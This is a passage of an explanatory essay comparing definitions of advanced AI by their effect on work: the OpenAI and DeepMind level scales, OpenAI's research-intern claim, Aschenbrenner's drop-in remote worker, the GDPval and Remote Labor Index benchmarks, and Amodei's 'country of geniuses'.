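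The best reply is that hospitals consist of people, each of whom works at a human level. If a system can do any one job in a hospital as well as the person who has it, 3,000 coordinated copies could match a hospital with 3,000 staff, without any copy being smarter than a nurse or a surgeon. AI would also meet the description if it did an organization's work only as well as the present staff do. For a two-person firm, a single system that works without rest might be enough.

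This reply works well for small organizations but less well for large ones. Running a hospital with 3,000 workers takes the ability to coordinate them, as well as workers who can each do their jobs. AI systems are also unlikely to remain only as capable as the staff for long. If they can do a day's office work in an hour, an organization made of them will do that work faster than any human one from the start. So level 5 would probably be superhuman in practice for a large organization, even though the definition doesn't require it.

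### Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI"

Google DeepMind researchers had already published a scale that separates several things OpenAI's scale combines. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare its written English only with that of fluent, literate adults. Generality is the range of tasks the system does that well. A system is either narrow, doing a clearly limited set of tasks, or general, doing a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

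| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator | Online marketplace where people do small tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
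| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

To earn a rating, a general system has to perform at that level on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues decline to name a percentage, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. The percentage chosen can greatly change a system's rating. Suppose a system reaches the 95th percentile on eight of a test's ten tasks and the 30th on the other two. If it has to reach a level on 80% of the tasks, it is an Expert AGI. If the requirement is 90%, it falls below Competent and is rated Emerging.

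Morris and colleagues place the charter's definition at level 4 and call it OpenAI's "threshold of labor replacement". This takes "outperform humans" to mean outperforming 99% of skilled adults. If "humans" means typical workers in a field, a system just above the 50th percentile would qualify, and that is only level 2. The charter also doesn't use the word "replacement". Morris and colleagues distinguish between a system that could substitute for workers and one that has done so, and they argue that a definition of AGI should require only the ability. They object that a definition based on economic value seems to require deployment. But in the charter "economically valuable" describes the work, which already has value because people are paid to do it, so a system could meet the definition without earning anything.

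Their separate scale for autonomy has six levels, numbered 0 to 5, based on how people and the system divide the work. At level 0, the bookkeeper at the building firm doesn't use AI. At level 1, the system is a tool that handles dull parts of a task she controls, such as checking her letters for mistakes. At level 2, it is a consultant and summarizes a supplier's contract when she asks. At level 3, they collaborate as equals on the cash forecast. At level 4, the system takes the lead in keeping the books, while she gives feedback and does some smaller tasks. At level 5, it keeps the books as an independent agent and asks for help when needed. Axios nevertheless wrote that neither company's levels referred to AI acting without human direction.

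All of these arrangements could use the same model. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but Morris and colleagues stress that it doesn't determine how much autonomy people will give a system. They note that we may develop an AGI "but choose not to deploy it autonomously". They compare this to a self-driving car, which a learner might still drive by hand to pass her driving test. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes the same argument with an example agent whose model, tools and surroundings stay fixed while its developers vary how much the user does.

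A system could therefore be better than 99% of bookkeepers and still be only a tool that a bookkeeper uses. Such a system is harder to place on OpenAI's scale, because level 3 requires independent work. It is also a problem for the charter's definition, because a system that nobody allows to act alone may be highly capable without being "highly autonomous" in use. The definition is easier to defend if "autonomous" refers to what a system could do on its own.

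Using AI as a tool can still eliminate jobs, since a firm with no extra work to do may need fewer bookkeepers. Morris and colleagues list the disruption of established industries as a risk even at autonomy level 1. They list mass labor displacement at autonomy level 4, which they expect Expert AGI to make possible. Expert AGI is one performance level below where they put OpenAI's threshold. Mass displacement at that level is plausible, since an employer can replace a worker without a machine that beats 99% of her profession.

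Critics have focused on how hard the scale would be to apply. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) divides generality into five grades because, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, two are too few. With only two, a system that masters a third of office work may count as narrow, alongside a chess program. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the scale highly for being explicit about generality and autonomy but finds no set procedure for revising the levels or the tests, and notes that both remain tied to Google DeepMind. The scale also needs data on how well people do the same tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes the levels as a first step and finds that existing tests still lack robust comparisons with people. Its own framework lists the mental abilities an AGI should match and has even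 less to do with jobs than the levels do.

### From research intern to automated researcher

OpenAI now measures its progress against the job of its own researchers. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman called it plausible that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The Decoder reported that Pachocki described the 2028 system as fully autonomous and able to run its own research projects. Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that by March 2026 Pachocki was imagining "a whole research lab in a data center". A lab is an organization, so this is level 5 again, limited to research.

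In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote, more cautiously, that they believed AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers" by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* read this as a retreat from full autonomy and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. The retreat may be smaller than it looks, because Altman and Pachocki's post still listed an automated AI researcher among the company's goals. OpenAI could build a system able to run a project alone and still have it work alongside people.

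On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the intern goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It describes the system planned for 2028 as working "under human supervision". People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

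OpenAI's measurements show that its researchers rely heavily on agents. By mid-August 2026, at the prices outside customers pay, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour people worked in the research organization. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

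eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents and not how many researchers they could replace. It is a measure of time and doesn't capture output. If an hour of an agent's time produces as much as an hour of a researcher's, agents do 76% of the work. If it produces a tenth as much, they do 24%. The figure could also be too low a guide to their contribution, because an agent that finishes a five-hour job in three minutes adds only three minutes to the total.

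How often people intervened is more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks with a checkable outcome, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 80 out of 100 such tasks, they would have finished fewer than 40 without help.

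This is compatible with OpenAI's claim, because its definition allows human direction and interns need help too, but it shows how modest the claim is. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed, and it includes tasks of a few days, while the intervention figure is for tasks of up to a day. OpenAI also chose the definition, collected the data and judged the result. The claim is probably true by OpenAI's definition, but "research intern" suggests somebody who can be left alone with a project for longer than these figures support.

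OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Output in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. This is weak evidence that agents do little of the planning, because a one-page plan can lead to months of coding. Planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. Still, the small share fits OpenAI's account of who sets the priorities. A system that did a whole lab's work would also have to take over those decisions.

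Automation has already changed what some OpenAI employees do. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as AI agents got good at such problems, and one team stopped the sessions to work on other improvements. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and those tasks could remain a bottleneck for years. But the company doesn't report whether it has hired fewer people than it otherwise would have, so we can't tell from its figures whether agents have replaced any researchers.

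OpenAI also hasn't promised to automate research regardless of the risks. It admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules the same weekend.

### Macrohard

Elon Musk has described a project, jokingly named Macrohard after Microsoft, that sounds more like level 5 than anything OpenAI has announced. Discussing it in August 2025, he argued that software companies were good candidates for full automation because they don't manufacture anything physical. In March 2026 he presented it as a joint project of xAI and Tesla, and wrote that "in principle, it is capable of emulating the function of entire companies", according to The Hans India's *Elon Musk Introduces "Macrohard," an AI-Run Venture Aiming to Replicate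 Software Companies*.

In this system, Grok reasons and makes decisions, while a Tesla agent watches a computer screen in real time and carries them out. Sulaiman Khan Ghori, who worked at xAI until early 2026, had described a similar system in January as one that would do "anything that a human does digitally".

Judged by its stated aim, Macrohard is a current attempt at level 5. But Musk's "in principle" is an important qualification, and The Hans India's report of the announcement includes no example from him of a company the system had emulated. The design he described also looks more like one employee at a computer than a company. A company would need many such agents, and a way to divide work between them and detect conflicts. Software is also the easiest case, since a system that could run a software company would still be unable to run a hospital.

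If it did work, Musk could use it to compete with software companies. Their programmers could then lose their jobs, just as a bookkeeper can when her firm's customers move to a rival that uses software.

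## The drop-in remote worker

A "drop-in remote worker" is an AI agent that an employer could put into an existing remote job without redesigning the work, so the standard is again one employee at a computer. Leopold Aschenbrenner used the phrase in *Situational Awareness* two months after OpenAI fired him, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He later founded an investment fund. The drop-in worker is therefore his own forecast and not a company's official goal, but he explains how a chatbot would become one in much more detail than OpenAI gives in its one-line descriptions of its levels.

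### From chatbot to worker

Aschenbrenner expected models to become smarter because developers would use more computing power and better algorithms. He estimated that, between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, these would together amount to a 100,000-fold increase in computing power, about as big a step as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He also expected developers to remove the limits that keep a smart model from being useful, which he called "unhobbling". The drop-in worker depends mainly on unhobbling. He thought it would need an underlying model somewhat better than GPT-4, but possibly not much better.

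One limit was that a model had no information about the company using it. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a clever new hire in her first five minutes, before she has read any documents or talked to any colleagues. After a month, she is useful. He proposed to "onboard" models through long context, by giving them a large amount of text at once, such as a company's files and message history. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already take in more than a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and had learned a little-used language from a dictionary and a grammar.

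Another limit was how long a model could think about a task. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week. At that rate, a few hundred tokens correspond to a few minutes of thought, 240,000 to a week and a million to about a month. GPT-4 could use only a few hundred coherently. He believed a fairly small amount of extra training in planning and correcting mistakes might let a model use millions.

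Finally, GPT-4 could only exchange text messages. A remote worker has to join video calls, send emails and use the company's software, so Aschenbrenner expected developers to let models operate a computer as people do. With all three limits gone, an agent could join a company, get to know it, and spend weeks completing a large project alone. He admitted that his forecast was very uncertain. Developers might run out of training data, or unhobbling might stall and leave "merely expert chatbots".

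Developers have since given models computers. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 2026 test in which each agent had a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications. Each agent could take screenshots, click and type, and had up to 24 hours for each project. The center, a research nonprofit, still counts operating such applications among agents' weakest skills.

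Models also think for much longer. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks taken from professional work. GPT-6 Astra, the model with which Greg Brockman welcomed the "AGI era", produced 5.1 million tokens on it, or about 42,000 a task if the total covers one attempt at each. That is seven hours of thought on Aschenbrenner's scale. Claude Opus 5.5 produced 21.5 million, or 29 hours a task. Yet Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% of the tasks and Astra 42.6%, a difference of one task. The two models ran in different software, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is a reason not to assume that a model has done a week's work because it produced a week's worth of tokens.

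Progress is hardest to see in onboarding. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI's researchers shortened the instructions for a set of professional tasks to 42% of their original length, mostly because the model struggled to work out the missing context. The missing details included where to find certain data in the attached files, so having the files wasn't enough. Newer models may well cope better. The essay *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* (2025) suggests that AI lacks memory, continuous learning and possibly judgment, but concedes that all of these are debatable.

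Long context also helps only with what somebody has written down. The bookkeeper at the building firm knows that one supplier always bills twice in December and that the owner pays another early because they are old friends. She could put both facts in a file for an agent to read, but she learned them by doing the job, and nobody would have thought to write them down before then. A drop-in worker would have to learn such things for itself and still remember them the following December.

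### Whether the workplace has to change

Aschenbrenner's most distinctive claim is that a drop-in worker would be much easier to adopt than weaker models. To use the weaker models, a company has to change its procedures and build software around them, which takes a lot of tedious work. A drop-in worker would need hardly any of this, because it would use the same tools as the person who had the job before. Aschenbrenner thought the drop-in worker might arrive before companies had finished adapting to the weaker models, in which case the economic value of AI could jump.

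That could happen because a firm can save money by waiting. Suppose an AI tool would save the building firm $12,000 a year, but setting it up and reorganizing the records around it would cost $20,000. The firm would get its money back after 20 months. If the owner expects a drop-in worker to make the tool useless before then, he does better to wait. When many owners think like this, few of them adopt anything until the drop-in worker arrives, and then they all adopt it at once.

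The calculation changes if somebody else does the reorganizing. A company that sells accounting software might spend $10 million designing a new way to keep books with AI and then sell it to 10,000 firms, at a design cost of $1,000 per firm. The building firm would recover that in a month. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore weakest for common work like bookkeeping, where one redesign suits thousands of customers, and stronger for jobs that differ from company to company.

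A human hire also fits in easily because the company already knows how to supervise people. A manager knows roughly what mistakes a new bookkeeper makes and where to look for them. AI systems make different mistakes. The Center for AI Safety gave several AI models a scanned floor plan and asked for, among other things, realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture should have been based on was malformed. A client used to human designers would probably conclude, wrongly, from the good picture that the 3D model was sound.

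An AI worker may be able to use a company's existing software, but the company will still need new ways to check the AI's work. It must also decide whether an agent may pay suppliers, and who is responsible if it pays the wrong one. These changes are smaller than rebuilding every procedure, and Aschenbrenner may be right that a drop-in worker would spread faster than earlier tools. But when he says companies could "just, well, drop them in", he leaves out that hiring also involves deciding how far to trust a worker.

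### Coworkers and a safety threshold

Aschenbrenner calls the same future systems both "coworkers" and "drop-in remote worker replacements". The first term suggests that the people already doing the work will keep their jobs, and the second that they will lose them. Developers have preferred the friendlier word for their products, as in Anthropic's workplace agent, Claude Cowork. The name is little guide to the effect on jobs, because an employer can buy an AI coworker for a team of five and then let the team shrink to three. Whether describing AI systems as workers influences what developers build is a separate question.

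Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links dangerous abilities to stronger safeguards, also used a worker as a measure. Before Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, one of those abilities was fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. This comes close to a drop-in remote worker for a single job. The ability calls for caution because AI that can do AI research could speed up its own development.

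Anthropic's threshold for caution is evidence only that the company took the possibility of an automated researcher seriously enough to prepare for it, not that it wants one, though it may for other reasons. The threshold was also a poor guide to office work in general. Entry-level research at an AI company is difficult, and a system might be able to fill a great many ordinary remote jobs before it could fill that one.

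### Two tests of paid work

Two tests published in the autumn of 2025 come closer than most to measuring whether AI can do remote work. For one of them, OpenAI's GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. Within those sectors they chose 44 occupations that consist mostly of digital tasks and have the highest total pay. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment.

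For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which, though they could sometimes recognize the model's work by its writing habits. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch, with experts rating its work as good as the professional's or better 47.6% of the time.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), made by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 whole projects that people had already completed, most of them through freelance platforms (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Each project includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer worked from and the finished product. Together, the projects took more than 6,000 hours and were worth about $144,000. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good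 as the freelancer's. Manus, the best agent at launch, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that professionals wrote for the test | Projects that people had already completed |
| Typical product | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, videos, designs, audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
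| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Best later score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, by February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

The later GDPval score comes from *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, in which Brand and Burnham (2026) compared the tests for the research organization Epoch AI. They suspected that Claude Opus 4.6 might score even higher if OpenAI tested it. The score is old for this field, but OpenAI didn't report GDPval results when it launched GPT-6 Astra.

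Claude Fable 5's RLI score means that evaluators accepted about 38 of its 240 projects. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both reported 16.1%, an early result based on the 218 projects that evaluators had finished by then.

Some of the rise since launch may come from better testing conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, agents had up to a day, a larger budget and a second agent that criticized the work until it had no more objections or the money ran out. But better models probably account for much of the increase. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored less than 4% after the testers extended the time limit and added software. The three models in the July round worked under similar conditions, but GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects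 and Fable 5 completed more than twice as many.

### Why the scores are so far apart

A model can do well on one test and terribly on the other. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest effort setting and 2.5% on the RLI at medium effort, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. More effort might have raised its RLI score, but hardly by enough to close the gap.

Project length seems to explain only part of the gap between GDPval and RLI scores. An average RLI project takes a person about four times as long as a GDPval task. If a project were simply four GDPval tasks in a row, and a model had a 74% chance of matching the professional at each, it would match the professional at all four about 30% of the time (0.74⁴ ≈ 0.30). When the GDPval score was 74%, the best RLI score was only 4%. Length would therefore account for 44 of the 70 points between them, leaving 26 unexplained.

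There is also direct evidence against it. On the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that success doesn't fall as projects take people longer, and may rise slightly. Agents take minutes to finish some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or trying out a video game, which a skilled person does quickly. However, Patwardhan and colleagues found that models do worse on GDPval's longer tasks.

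The kind of work matters more. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, and its products are mostly office documents, which suit models that learned mainly from text. RLI evaluators must be able to see or hear each product in a web browser, so the test excludes work such as back-end programming and includes many designs, animations and 3D models. Brand and Burnham point out that models are generally weaker at such media. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter issue on AI and the economy, likewise attributes the gap to what the tasks contain and how much context they provide.

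A project is also easier to fail than a document. A report with one weak paragraph may still be as good as the professional's, but a video that stops halfway is useless. Of the failures that Scale Labs analyzed, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt files, and 14.8% had parts that didn't match, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next. Some failed in more than one way.

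Neither score is therefore the share of remote work that AI can do. The February scores would average 39% if half of all remote work were like GDPval and half like the RLI, and 67% if nine-tenths were like GDPval and the rest like the RLI. Nobody knows the right proportions, and much remote work resembles neither test. Both leave out work that consists of talking to people, such as tutoring or customer service.

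### Months instead of days

Even a perfect score on both tests wouldn't show that a system could hold a job. In each test, an agent gets one set of instructions, works alone and submits the result. Nobody changes the instructions halfway through or says an earlier version was better. An employee has to handle such changes, prioritize competing deadlines, and answer for her work when it is audited months later. Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores would suggest a good assistant for separate tasks more than a drop-in replacement for a worker.

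Rare mistakes matter much more when an agent works for months. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts review the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a professional. The experts judged most of the losing work usable, or even better than the professional's, but about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. GPT-5 won 39% of the time, so at most 61% of its work lost, and at most 1.8% of all its work, or one task in 55, was catastrophic. An agent that did one such task every working day could produce catastrophic work as often as once every 11 weeks. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and newer models may be safer, but employers would want to know this rate as well as the success rate. They would also need the same rate for people, which the experiment didn't measure.

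The standard response is to have somebody check the work, and the GDPval figures show how much that costs. Let *H* be the time a professional needs for a task, *R* the time she needs to review the model's attempt, *M* the time the model takes, and *w* the chance that its attempt is good enough. If she tries the model once and does the task herself when the result is poor, the expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*.

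On average, the professional took 404 minutes to do a task (*H*) and 109 to review the model's output (*R*). GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, so it was 90 times as fast as the professional. But it succeeded on 39% of tasks (*w* = 0.39), so the whole process took 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time, and using it made the professional slower than working alone. With these review times, a model has to succeed at more than 28% of tasks to save any time.

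The formula also gives an upper limit on the speedup. If the model always succeeded but the professional still reviewed everything, each task would take 113.5 minutes, and she would work about 3.6 times as fast. Improving the model can't raise that figure as long as she checks all its work with the same care. She might learn to check faster, as Patwardhan and colleagues expect. But a drop-in worker has to be good enough that nobody needs to check most of its work. Establishing that takes a record of reliability in the same job, which a test of separate tasks can't provide.

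AI can't yet take over the checking in much of this work either. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and assessed them as a client would. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so an employer who relied on it would have approved a lot of bad work.

Other researchers have tested models in more realistic settings. APEX-Agents uses tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and puts the relevant files among many irrelevant ones. Brand and Burnham report that in February 2026 the best model passed 30% of the test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's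 general index of AI ability. This is the most relevant evidence on drop-in workers so far, because an actual employer judged models against what it expects of its staff. But it comes from one small research organization, whose work is probably harder than most office jobs.

A better test would last longer. An agent could keep the books of an imaginary firm for six simulated months, with some tasks that depend on earlier ones, a change in the tax rules in the third month and an owner who sometimes contradicts himself. The testers would count how often a person had to step in and check whether that happened less often in the sixth month than in the first. A human bookkeeper would take the same test. It would be expensive, but employers already pay for similar information when they hire people on six months' probation.

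### A worker with two weak spots

The idea of a drop-in worker fits real systems badly because their abilities are uneven. Suppose a program is ten times as good as the building firm's bookkeeper at eight of her ten tasks, but half as good at the other two (chasing late payments and going through the accounts with the owner). If she scores 1 at every task, the program averages 8.1. But its lowest score is 0.5, and when every task is essential, the lowest score determines whether it can take over the job. A system that scored 1.1 at every task would be a drop-in worker, even though its average would be barely above hers.

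Software that fails the drop-in standard can still put people out of work. Nobody would hire the uneven software to replace the bookkeeper outright, because customers would pay late and the owner would stop trusting the accounts. But firms would still have good reason to use it for the tasks it does well. Five building firms could then share one bookkeeper for the two weak tasks, and the other four bookkeepers would lose their jobs.

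The owner could also build new work around the software's strengths. Matching the ledger to the bank statement takes the bookkeeper four hours a week, so nobody would pay her to do it every night. Software could do it nightly in minutes and compare each new bill with all of that supplier's past bills. The owner would learn of a cash shortage weeks earlier, and the bookkeeper would spend her time on the problems the software found. Brand and Burnham expect a similar shift even if models reach top scores on the tests, with people doing less of the work by hand and more planning, delegating and checking.

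Prices support the same conclusion. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 a project. A client who tried it on every kind of project, and used up the budget each time, would spend about $950 for each acceptable product, more than the average of $633 a project cost with a person. A client who used it only for what agents do well, such as sound effects or logos, might save a great deal. That client would need to know what the software does well and divide up the work accordingly, which is the opposite of dropping it into a job designed for a person.

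Freelance work shows early signs of such a reorganization. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, finds that demand is shifting between services, that clients ask for new combinations of skills, and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours. Both companies benefit if AI-related freelancing looks healthy. Freelancers who do other kinds of work could also be getting less of it even as AI projects grow, so the finding supports the idea of new work but doesn't show how many people will have it.

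Developers may close the gaps, as Amodei expects. But if the software improves at every task at the same rate, it will be 20 times as good as the bookkeeper at entering bills by the time it matches her at talking to the owner. The first system that could take her place would then be so much better at most of her job that few employers would want to keep the job as it was. Some would still drop the system into her job at first, because that is the quickest way to start.

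## Anthropic's "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

A drop-in remote worker is a single AI employee. Dario Amodei describes millions of them at once, each more capable than a leading human expert. He defines this kind of AI at the start of *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on what AI could do for health, poverty and government if everything went well.

### Six properties

Amodei avoids the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and too closely associated with hype and science fiction. He prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". His definition has six parts.

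| Property | What Amodei specifies |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing |
| Interfaces | Everything a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet |
| Autonomy | Works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when necessary |
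| Physical control | Has no body, but can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer |
| Copies and speed | Millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed |
| Coordination | Copies can work on unrelated tasks or together, as human colleagues would |

There are no Nobel Prizes for programming, mathematics or engineering, so "Nobel Prize winner" has to mean someone at the very top of a field. Amodei uses "intelligence" to mean a general ability to solve problems, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity.

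The interface requirement is harder to meet than it looks. A system has to beat laureates only in "most" relevant fields, but Amodei also wants it to do everything a person can do through a computer, from ordering materials to making videos, more skillfully than the most capable people in the world. A system that proved famous theorems but made videos badly would still fall short. Claude Fable 5 was far from meeting this requirement in July 2026, when it matched ordinary freelancers on only 15.8% of the Remote Labor Index projects.

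A single copy with the first four properties would already be a drop-in worker, and the last two turn it into a population. Amodei assumes the computers used to train the model can then run millions of copies of it, so the developer would have the whole "country" almost as soon as training finished. He based the speed on 2024 models, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20.

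### A million copies at ten times human speed

A million copies running at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in an hour as ten million people. Because the copies could run all 168 hours of the week, while people work about 40, they would do as many hours of work as 42 million full-time employees (1,000,000 × 10 × 168 ÷ 40). At 100 times human speed, the figure would be 420 million.

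In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million geniuses who can take ten mental steps for every one a human takes. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) raises the number of geniuses to 100 million. He doesn't derive either number, so they are best read as illustrations.

Output wouldn't grow in proportion to any of these figures. An air force that is short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and Amodei thinks we should likewise ask what else runs short once intelligence is plentiful. Time is one limit, because cells grow and engineers build hardware only so fast. Data is another, since particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and smarter physicists would have the same problem. Some systems are so chaotic that even an enormous increase in computing power would let us predict them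 only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and governments also slow progress, as they did with nuclear power, and no amount of intelligence can change the laws of physics.

The effect of waiting is easy to calculate. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four of them spent thinking and six spent on experiments and trials. At ten times human speed, the thinking takes about five months and the project 6.4 years. At 100 times, the project still takes just over six years. Millions of extra copies don't help this one drug either, because they can't make cells grow faster. They can work on other drugs at the same time, but if the world's laboratories have room for 1,000 such projects, a larger population of geniuses will still complete only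 1,000 until somebody builds more laboratories.

Intelligence can loosen some of these limits. If better-designed experiments cut the six years to two, the drug takes 2.4 years, about a quarter of the original time. Amodei guesses that biology will speed up tenfold overall, making 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He is very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others. He also expects AI to build better AI but, by similar reasoning, thinks other limits will make this matter less than people imagine.

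Amodei's case for a tenfold speedup is that a few discoveries, about one a year, drive most progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could make them much faster. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries were also made later than they could have been. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to use it to edit genes. This is reasonable evidence that intelligence matters, but weaker evidence for a tenfold speedup. The same people may succeed repeatedly because early success brings them money and staff, and any discovery looks overdue in hindsight.

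Regulatory approval could be the tightest limit. Amodei later said that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through it in the United States or Europe. At that pace, a drug AI discovers in year four would reach patients in year eleven or twelve, after the five to ten years in his forecast. He points out that regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months and argues that very effective drugs get approved faster. He also wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some tests. Arena Magazine praised the essay but objected that it didn't say what a country would have to do to get the benefits on his timescale.

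### New work and existing jobs

Much of what Amodei hopes for is work that nobody does successfully today. If a few thousand copies of the AI find a way to prevent Alzheimer's disease, they will have done something no worker can do now, although demand for carers may eventually fall. In this sense the country of geniuses is less of a threat to workers than a drop-in worker, which an employer would buy to fill an existing job.

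But the same copies could also do existing jobs. One copy running all week at ten times human speed could work as many hours as 42 bookkeepers. Out of a million copies, ten thousand could work as many hours as 420,000 bookkeepers, leaving the other 99% free for medicine.

The limits that slow cures do little to protect the bookkeeper's job. If a supplier takes three days to answer a question about a bill, the AI has to wait three days, just as she does. The AI only has to match her pace to take over her job, but it has to speed up laboratories and regulators to deliver a century of medical progress in a decade. Powerful AI could therefore affect office jobs before it cures many diseases.

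Even Amodei's main example includes work that people already do. He describes AI as "a virtual biologist who performs all the tasks biologists do", rather than as a tool for analyzing their data. It would control robots or tell people which experiments to run, as a professor does with graduate students. If it planned ten times as many experiments and robots were scarce, laboratories might hire more technicians, but the biologists who used to plan the experiments would have less to do. Amodei is more careful elsewhere in the essay, where he says he isn't suggesting that we literally replace judges, though he thinks AI could make legal decisions more impartial.

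The clearest sign that he has existing jobs in mind is a footnote in his January 2026 essay. To show that an AI company could plausibly earn $3 trillion a year, he starts with the total value of the world's labor, $60 trillion. A company that had a quarter of that market and charged 20% of what people cost would earn $3 trillion. In this calculation, AI does work that would cost $15 trillion if people did it. He offers it as a check on a revenue figure, not as Anthropic's business plan, and he expects cheaper labor to create extra demand, but he still measures the market by what employers now pay people.

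### From an essay to government policy

Anthropic (2025) used the definition in its 6 March 2025 response to a White House request for ideas for an AI action plan. In its summary of the submission, Anthropic listed the essay's properties but set the bar for intelligence slightly lower, at "matching or exceeding" Nobel laureates. It also cited the essay when it wrote that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei had been less confident in the essay, writing that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

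By June 2026, he thought powerful AI was likely if progress continued at the same rate for another year or two, which would mean between mid-2027 and mid-2028. That is somewhat later than the date Anthropic gave the White House.

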